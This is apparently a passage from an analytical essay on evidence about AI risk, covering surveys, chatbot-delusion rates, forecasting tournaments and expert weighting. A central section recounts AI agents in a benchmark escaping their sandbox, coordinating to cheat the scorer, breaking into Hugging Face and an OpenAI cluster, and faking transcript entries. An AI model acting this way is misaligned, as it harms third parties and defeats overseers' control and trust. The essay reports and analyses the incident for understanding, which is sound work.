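But the security survey included a made-up attack as a check, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. The knowledgeable group was not detectably more worried about that one. If they had simply been anxious people who read a lot about security, the fake attack should have worried them more too. So in security, knowledge seems to have made people's concern more selective, whatever started it. Field's survey included no made-up danger and would have been more informative with one.

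Field also found that the more concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine-learning engineering. The same kind of evidence could therefore be used to argue that people worry about AI risk because they know too little about engineering, or that they doubt it because they know too little about alignment research. These correlations don't support either explanation strongly. It seems most likely that people read about what they already find important, and that the reading then modestly changes some minds.

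### Facts about systems and opinions about the future

In a 2023 questionnaire, Grosse and colleagues asked each respondent for both facts, such as who could reach their training data, and ratings from 1 to 100, such as how likely they were to notice an attack. The researchers built the table of six attacks from the factual answers, but dropped several of the ratings because the responses were spread out around 50. The sliding scale may partly explain this, but few practitioners have any record of how many attacks they missed, whereas they can look up who has access to a database.

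Opinions are also more sensitive to wording. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but campaigners and sceptics could each appear to have expert support by quoting only the figure that suits them.

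By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, a practitioner's job title adds little to an opinion of this kind, because nobody has had repeated practice, with quick and clear feedback, at predicting how very advanced AI will behave. Surveying a thousand experts instead of a hundred would measure expert opinion more precisely, but the experts would still lack that practice. Such surveys are still worth running to find out where people disagree and which arguments they have never encountered.

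Survey facts can be used directly in arguments about deployed systems. In 2023, someone asking whether outsiders could copy a typical company's model could have started from the survey's 35% and adjusted for what they knew about the company. Survey answers can be wrong, for example when respondents don't know about an open route into their own system. Pan and colleagues are following up their survey by auditing deployed agents directly.

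Researchers can often replace an opinion question with a factual one. For example, more than a third of Field's respondents agreed that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Researchers could instead ask a company that runs agents who can stop one, how long it took the last time somebody tried, and what the agent had done by then. The company's logs would probably be a better source than its staff for the last two answers.

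## Usage records and incident investigations

A company's logs record what users typed and what agents did, so they don't depend on memory as survey answers do. The logs can show how often something happened, even if nobody at the company noticed it at the time. Outsiders rarely see the logs. They usually get a percentage, or a report by somebody the company gave access to, and have to judge how far to trust it.

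### From conversations to a percentage

OpenAI uses software to flag worrying ChatGPT conversations because there are too many conversations for people to read. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Staff wrote guides defining what counts as a sign, asked outside clinicians to review the definitions, and applied them to real conversations.

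In a footnote, OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.02% of users show the signs, and the software catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.054% of everyone else. It would then flag 0.07% of users, and more than three quarters of those would be false alarms. If the software instead flagged 0.07% of users with no false alarms but missed half the real cases, the true rate would be 0.14%. OpenAI published neither error rate, so outsiders can't tell which of these is closer to the truth.

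The definition of "possible signs" matters as much as the software, and outsiders don't know whether it would cover a novelist drafting a scene or a patient describing an episode from years ago.

OpenAI also chose when to publish its estimates. Raicu recounts in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that the next day the New York Times ran an opinion article by Steven Adler, who had led safety research at OpenAI until late 2024. Adler objected that the company had given no figures for earlier months, so readers couldn't tell whether the problem was growing or shrinking. Only someone with the logs can supply those figures, and OpenAI warned that its future measurements may not be comparable with these.

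The size of the improvement OpenAI reports depends on who does the grading. On a set of difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated graders found that an update cut GPT-5's share of unacceptable answers from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. In live traffic, OpenAI estimated a drop of 65%. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired answers. These figures don't contradict one another, because the comparisons use different conversations and starting points. But OpenAI used its guides both to teach the model and to track its progress, and models tend to score best on tests that follow the guides used to train them. I would put more weight on the clinicians' figure, although they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

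### Do chatbots draw people into delusion?

The threat model is that a chatbot trained to please agrees with a user's strange idea, the user returns with a stronger version, and the belief hardens until the user loses touch with reality. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might do this to people prone to psychosis. His argument was speculative because hardly any cases had been documented. He knew delusions professionally but had no inside knowledge of chatbots.

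In 2025, doctors in San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had also been short of sleep and was taking prescription stimulants. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in the same city, said he had seen 12 people that year who went to hospital after losing touch with reality in connection with AI, and that most had other vulnerabilities. James MacCabe of King's College London objected to the popular name "AI psychosis" because the reported cases involved delusions but few of the other symptoms of psychosis.

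Case reports are good evidence that the sequence occurs, and they include details that logs don't, such as whether the person was hospitalized. But they can't be used to estimate a rate, because nobody knows how many patients the cases were drawn from. Østergaard and colleagues later searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, often by reinforcing delusions. The search would have missed anyone whose doctor never asked about chatbots.

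In August 2025 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander surveyed readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, about AI-linked psychosis in themselves and people close to them. From about 4,000 responses, he estimated that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 people develop it each year, depending on how strict the definition is. His readers are not typical of the public, and they could report only cases they had heard about.

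In January 2026, Anthropic published a larger study of its chatbot Claude. It ran a classifier on about 1.5 million conversations from one week to look for ways Claude might disempower people, for example by distorting their beliefs or making their decisions for them. Based on the text, the classifier rated about 1 conversation in 1,300 as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In most cases, Anthropic couldn't know what the user went on to believe.

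| Source | What it counted | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Users active in a given week |
| Anthropic | Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.08% | Conversations in one week |
| Østergaard and colleagues | Patients apparently harmed by chatbot use | 0.07% | Psychiatric patients in one region |
| Alexander | New cases of psychosis linked to AI | 0.001 to 0.01% | People, per year |

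Three of the four rates are almost identical by coincidence. If each Claude user had 20 conversations a week and the bad ones fell at random, a rate of 1 conversation in 1,300 would mean that 1.5% of users had at least one bad conversation that week. If the bad conversations all came from a few people who had no other kind, 0.08% of users would have had one. A doctor would not see signs of psychosis in most of these conversations.

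OpenAI's rate isn't directly comparable with Alexander's, because OpenAI counted everyone who showed signs, whatever the cause, while Alexander counted only cases that people linked to AI. OpenAI's rate is much higher, and the gap widens when both are yearly. If a person's signs last ten weeks, a weekly rate of 0.07% means that about 1 user in 275 develops them each year, which is 36 times Alexander's higher estimate. But schizophrenia alone affects roughly 0.3% of people worldwide. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were typical, about 2.4 million of them would have it, so OpenAI could have found its 560,000 even if ChatGPT had never made anyone ill.

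The studies are compatible, but mainly because they measure different things. Together with the case reports, they make it likely that chatbots worsen some people's delusions and that such cases are rare as a share of users. None of them shows how many of these people would have been well without a chatbot.

OpenAI may be able to test for cause using logs it already has. It could run its detection software on the conversations from its April 2025 tests of GPT-4o and compare users of the sycophantic version with the others. With about a million users in each group, this comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.07% and 0.06%. The tests may have been too small or too short to show a difference, but finding one would be much better evidence of cause than another overall percentage.

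In Anthropic's study, users gave more thumbs-ups than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. They also rated conversations favourably when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. These ratings are roughly what one would expect if a model learns to validate delusions when it is trained on thumbs-ups, as OpenAI's withdrawn version of GPT-4o was.

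### When a search finds nothing

A company may also search its logs for some harm and find no cases. This is more reassuring the more conversations it searched. If each conversation has a probability *p* of containing the harm, and the conversations are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *n* is large, this chance is about 5% at *p* = 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper limit on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 0.3% limit on Gemini's failure rate in DeepMind's shutdown tests comes from this rule, since the tests found no failures in 1,000 runs.

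If the detector catches only a share *s* of real cases, the limit rises to 3/(*n* × *s*). If it catches half of real cases and flags none in a million conversations, the limit is 6 per million. A service that handles a billion conversations could still have up to 6,000 cases.

Conversations usually aren't independent, either. If the million conversations came from 50,000 people and the harm depends mostly on the person, the company effectively has 50,000 observations. With the same detector, the limit is then 120 per million users.

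The least reliable number in the formula is usually *s*. A company can estimate it by planting known cases in the data and measuring what share the detector finds, but it can plant only the kinds of case it has thought of. OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud and not for psychological distress, so their *s* for distress was close to zero, and even a very large number of conversations with no detected cases would not have shown that distress was rare.

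### The break-in at Hugging Face

A single confirmed case is enough to show that something can happen. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any human telling them to.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. But they shared an internal service for installing software, and some found they could use it to leave messages and get online. They then spent several days working together to cheat on the benchmark, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

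The agents did limited damage. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI invited two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spoke with nine of its researchers, and received a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them but supplied computing credits worth about $400,000. It also chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from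 the report. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had already proposed, and OpenAI requested the seventh.

The investigators' visit was originally meant to last two days and cover about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample couldn't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. On the investigators' third visit, OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts that it had selected only because the agent had used the message board, and they revised their report considerably.

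### How many agents, and why

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

As with the delusion estimates, it is easy to confuse the denominators of these figures. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, only 4% used the board and just over 2% attacked Hugging Face. The 4% shows that agents rarely strayed this far, but the 90% shows that few held back once they had found the others. An operator needs both figures because one agent was enough to start the board.

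The agents' main motive seems to have been their score. Many had been given tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30 to 40% of its target programs. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving anything. But they thought the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, so they looked for a way to fool it, hoping to find clues in Hugging Face's systems.

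The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other runs, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators had no time to check these tags closely, though the transcripts they quote support the main finding.

The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer. A LessWrong reader commenting on the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, said the agents had "confabulated" this check. Another replied that ExploitGym's public code contains one, so the agents had made a reasonable inference about the wrong version. The first reader agreed and withdrew the word. One checkable fact was enough to correct the claim, and the correction matters to the threat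 model because a system that reasons well from a false premise is more dangerous than one that makes things up.

The agents also tried to hide what they had done. At least 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small and obvious tests. About 20% of the agents showed an interest in tampering under a strict definition, and about 50% did under a looser one. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a human.

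### What the investigators couldn't settle

Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had managed to rewrite its real transcript after the fact. They argue that if some agents had learned to erase the evidence, one would expect to see some intermediate attempts as well, and they saw only crude tests. This argument is better than an estimate from the rule of three, by which no cases in 1,300 transcripts gives an upper limit of 0.23%, or 0.46% if the investigators would have noticed half of any successes. The rule fits badly here because the agents shared their methods, so the transcripts aren't independent, and because an agent that succeeded completely would have left nothing to find.

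The investigators also relied on AI for most of the reading, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, also powered about 5% of the agents involved. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them on purpose, though they saw no sign of it.

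An internal research model accounted for the other 95%. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026), the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", so nobody could query it or rerun it under different conditions. The restriction may have been prudent, but it ruled out the kind of experiment DeepMind's team ran on Gemini.

The investigators did not examine several of the most important questions because they were outside the agreed scope: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

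### What OpenAI added

OpenAI answered some of these questions in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as the outside report. It dates the first message between agents to May 12, during training. An internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. Their repairs happened to wipe it, testing resumed, and agents had built a new one by July 8. NASA had likewise kept flying the space shuttle after its seals showed unexpected damage.

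The period covered by the outside investigators also left out the attack on OpenAI itself. Between July 13 and July 19, agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI later said that five agents had run commands on its research computers on July 19, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). This supports the outside investigators' conclusion about motive, since most of the agents had been looking for the grading code at Hugging Face.

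OpenAI reported that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, which is strong evidence that hopeless tasks caused the behaviour. OpenAI also found that cheating by probing the test system had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded it. It believes that the unauthorized messages began as a side effect of training models to work in teams. Nobody outside the company has been able to check either explanation.

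OpenAI said that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The system had not been running on these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitoring, and a detector will usually do well on a case its developers have just studied. A fairer test would use kinds of incidents the developers hadn't seen.

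Hugging Face, the victim, cut off the agents on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, and OpenAI connected it to the intrusion a day later. Hugging Face's earlier detection fits Lahsen's finding that people close to a system, but outside the team that built it, sometimes see its faults sooner, although OpenAI staff had already seen the board in May.

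### Which predictions came true

The incident most clearly supports the old warning that AI systems will exploit any gap between a score and what people meant by it. Researchers had been documenting this for a decade, mostly in harmless settings such as video games. In this case, the same fault led to a crime against another company.

The evidence for instrumental convergence was mixed. Agents with different tasks sought the same resources, and 66 of the 100 classified agents showed a broad interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. But some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn about the scorer. One of them reasoned, "Sacrifice rational". Many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances and so had little to lose, but a strong survival drive would still have kept them from offering.

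The incident also bears on the argument about instructions between the DeepMind researcher and the commenter. ExploitGym's instructions limited agents to the specified flaw. Agents often recognized that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and most went ahead anyway, which counts against the researcher's hope that better models will respect constraints they understand. However, OpenAI found in later tests that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, another sign that test prompts can mislead about real use. But if 5% of agents would otherwise compromise infrastructure, a hundredfold drop would still leave 15 doing so in a run of 30,000.

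Security engineers who advise treating the model as an untrusted part of a larger system were also right. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but it failed because a service inside it had previously unknown flaws.

Other predictions remain untested. The agents weren't pursuing a lasting plan against humans, and their efforts largely collapsed on July 12, when many of their runs ended at once for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Predictions about how a more capable group would behave still depend on the extrapolation premise. The problem seems unlikely to be limited to one company, since Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing.

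How much credit the alignment community deserves depends on how specific its predictions were. A LessWrong moderator who recommended the outside report wrote that the broad pattern "was already predicted long ago", but admitted to not having accurately predicted the details, such as agents recruiting others to sacrifice themselves. Suppose a worried person had given a 90% chance to some serious incident of this kind by the end of 2026, and a sceptic had given 30%. The incident favours the worried person's view by a ratio of 3 to 1. The evidence would be much stronger if they had predicted that agents would find one another, share a way to cheat, and attack an outside company to learn how they were being graded.

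## Forecasting records and structured disagreement

A worried person's 90% forecast can be compared with a sceptic's 30% only if both people wrote down their numbers before the event. Several studies have collected such forecasts, from people about their own work and from experts and skilled amateurs about the future of AI. A few also tested whether months of organised argument would change participants' minds.

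### How fast developers thought they were

METR, the evaluator that later investigated the Hugging Face break-in, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, from large projects they regularly worked on. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools.

The developers predicted that AI would cut the time a task took by 24%, and after finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. METR also asked economists and machine-learning researchers for forecasts, and they predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The practitioners came closer than these outsiders, but they also wrongly expected AI to save time.

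The developers' belief afterwards is more worrying than their forecast, because by then they had done the work. Kahneman and Klein's conditions help explain this belief, because a developer learns within minutes whether the code runs but never how long the same task would have taken the other way.

The slowdown no longer describes AI tools well. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The trial estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both estimates are compatible with no effect.

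METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. A developer might have one such issue and nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI. If the developer submits only the nine, the trial shows no effect, although AI would have cut the total for all ten from 38 hours to 20.

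Developers seem to have some idea of which tasks AI will help with. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial time saving, compared with 6% overall. These effects are small and noisy, so they are only weak evidence.

Meanwhile, people's estimates of their own gains from AI have grown. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two groups did different work, and value isn't the same as speed, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious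 about self-reported gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two measures. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

METR's newest method doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compares two models, its result can't be compared with the 19% slowdown. As of December 2026, AI probably speeds up most developers, and better models do so more, but nobody has a trustworthy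 figure for the total speed-up.

### A tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The other 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The AI experts did not need experience running deployed systems, so the tournament compares specialists with generalists more than practitioners with outsiders.

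Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams that eventually mixed the two groups. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the results. These are the median forecasts for 2100, with AI specialists as the experts in the first two rows:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
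| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Any cause leads to human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about AI than about catastrophes in general. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters'.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views, although both had four months and a financial incentive to do so. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no one is ever likely to prove them wrong. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

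At least some of the stubbornness may have been reasonable, because an argument that someone has already taken into account has a likelihood ratio of 1 when they hear it again, however well it is put. Many specialists in AI risk must have known the standard objections for years. This explanation fits the superforecasters less well, since some of them were presumably new to the subject.

### Searching for the questions that divide people

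In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group, this time using an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, talking and forecasting. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a near-total collapse, by 2100.

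The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. According to the institute's 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments.

The collaboration ruled out some explanations for the disagreement, including that the sceptics expected AI to stay weak. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. For a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed, and about whether people would notice trouble and respond in time. The groups also disagreed about the burden of proof. Sceptics thought a claim as extreme as human extinction needed very strong evidence, while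 the worried group thought anyone proposing to build something more capable than people should have to show that it was safe.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates most. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow the gap of 20 percentage points by only about one point.

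An example with invented numbers shows why even a good crux may close so little of the gap between a worried person and a sceptic. Suppose the worried person puts the risk at 20% and gives the finding a 50% chance. Their estimate would rise to 25% if the finding came and fall to 15% if it didn't. The sceptic puts the risk at 0.12%, gives the finding a 10% chance, and would move to 0.3% if it came and 0.1% if it didn't. Each expects their own estimate to stay the same on average, because anyone who expected to become less worried should already be less worried. But the sceptic thinks the finding unlikely, and so expects the worried person to fall to 16% on average, while the worried person expects the sceptic to rise to 0.2%. They would still be far apart whether or not the finding came.

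### The first answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened:

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
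| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of the four results favours the experts' forecasts by a ratio of between 2 and 4. The results aren't independent, because faster-than-expected progress in language models would produce all four. If they count as one observation, the combined ratio is about 3. Multiplying the ratios as though the results were independent gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

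The climate technology forecasts are a reason for even more caution, because both groups expected too much progress and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may simply tend to expect faster progress, which would explain why they did better on AI but worse on carbon capture. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate.

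Neither group did well against very simple forecasting rules. The typical participant failed to beat predicting no change or extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

The 2025 check also did not settle the argument about existential risk. People with more accurate short-range forecasts were no more or less worried about 2100 than the others. The worried side did better on the speed of AI progress, but its estimates of extinction risk are as untested as the sceptics'. A critic who says that events have vindicated the worried side therefore needs to specify which forecasts they mean.

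### Events that moved the forecasters

The institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups halved in nine months without an organised debate. Most individuals barely changed their estimates, though, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

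On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster AI progress or a higher chance of harm than experts do. Their median forecast for when AI will be able to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability is 2028, while the experts' is 2030. In the next wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

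The experts' forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 depend on how fast AI advances. If progress to 2030 is slow, and AI is no more than a capable assistant, their median probability is 2%. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work, it is 10%. A sceptic and a worried person could therefore give probabilities that differ by a factor of five because they disagree only about the pace of progress.

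Such questions need careful wording. In an early wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each progress scenario as the best description of 2030, then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. Someone certain that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" would answer 23%, even if they thought that view could not win a majority. Readers on the EA Forum found the error from the text of the question alone, and the institute corrected its report.

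Even the raised forecasts may have been too low. In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI could do software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In the panel's first report, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) noted that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of the imminent superintelligence that the heads of AI companies were warning about.

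Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that his own forecasts were also too slow. He suggests that if a company head said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to 18 months.

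This is some of the best evidence that insiders forecast better, and it comes from people with an obvious reason to exaggerate. They know their unreleased models and their plans for the next one, which helps them forecast a few months ahead. But anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would have looked good in this period, just as they would have looked bad on carbon capture. The evidence also concerns what AI can do, and the heads of companies have no comparable record of forecasting what their products do to people.

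METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusual access to the company, led some forecasters to change their forecasts within days. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. All of them now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Previously, the forecaster among them who expected it soonest had given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

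The forecasters' most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. The report would therefore need a likelihood ratio of more than 24 to make the speed-up more likely than not. An independent group with inside access might provide evidence that strong. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the forecasters could weigh METR's judgment but couldn't check it. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

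### Weighting experts by their record

When experts disagree and argument doesn't help, a decision-maker can average their forecasts or give some experts more weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for choosing the weights by testing the experts. Engineers and scientists have used it to assess risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions.

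Each expert answers the questions of real interest and also a set of test questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know and the expert does not. For every quantity, the expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance, and one with a 95% chance. The analyst then counts where the true answers fell. Here are invented results for two experts, Ana and Ben, on 20 test questions:

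| Where the truth fell | Perfect calibration | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Above the 95% value | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Ben's 90% ranges contained the truth 14 times out of 20, or 70%, which is typical of overconfident people.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by luck, get counts at least this far from the ideal. For each row, let *s* be the expert's actual share and *p* the ideal share (0.05 or 0.45). Adding up *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four rows gives 0.044 for Ana and 0.154 for Ben. Multiplying by twice the number of questions gives 1.78 and 6.15. A standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom) converts these into scores of 0.62 for Ana and 0.10 for Ben.

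Scoring calibration alone would reward an expert for giving enormous ranges, so Cooke also scores informativeness, which measures how much each forecast differs from an even spread over all plausible values. Suppose the answers are percentages from 0 to 100. Ana typically gives 30, 50 and 70 as her three values, and Ben gives 40, 50 and 60. Ana puts 5% of her probability below 30, where an even spread would put 30%, and 45% between 30 and 50, where an even spread would put 20%. Her forecast is symmetrical, so her score is 2 × [0.05 × ln(0.05/0.30) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.20)], or 0.55. Ben's ranges are narrower, and his score is 1.15.

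An expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Ana gets 0.62 × 0.55 = 0.34, and Ben gets 0.10 × 1.15 = 0.12. Scaled to add up to 100%, the weights are 74% for Ana and 26% for Ben. If Ana's forecast implies a 10% chance of a serious failure and Ben's implies 40%, the weighted average is 18%, compared with 25% with equal weights.

A badly calibrated expert gets little weight, even if their ranges are narrow. If half of the correct answers had fallen outside Ben's ranges, evenly above and below, his calibration score would have been 0.00014 and his weight almost zero. Analysts often set a minimum score and ignore the answers of any expert who falls below it.

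### Does the weighting help?

The fair way to test Cooke's method is to set the weights using some of the test questions and see how well the combined forecast does on the others. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies in 2017, and performance weights beat equal weights in 26. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur less than once in 1,000 times. Cooke and colleagues later analyzed 530 experts and found that about three quarters had calibration scores below 0.05. An equally weighted average therefore usually gives most of its weight to people whose stated ranges are much too narrow or in the wrong place.

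Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, had found weaker support for performance weights. In 2008 he tested them by leaving out one question at a time, and they won in only nine of 14 studies. A result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in five. Colson and Cooke answer that this procedure is biased, because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who got it wrong, and the weighted forecast is then tested on that same question. The objection is sound, and the larger test is more convincing, although one of its authors invented the weighting method.

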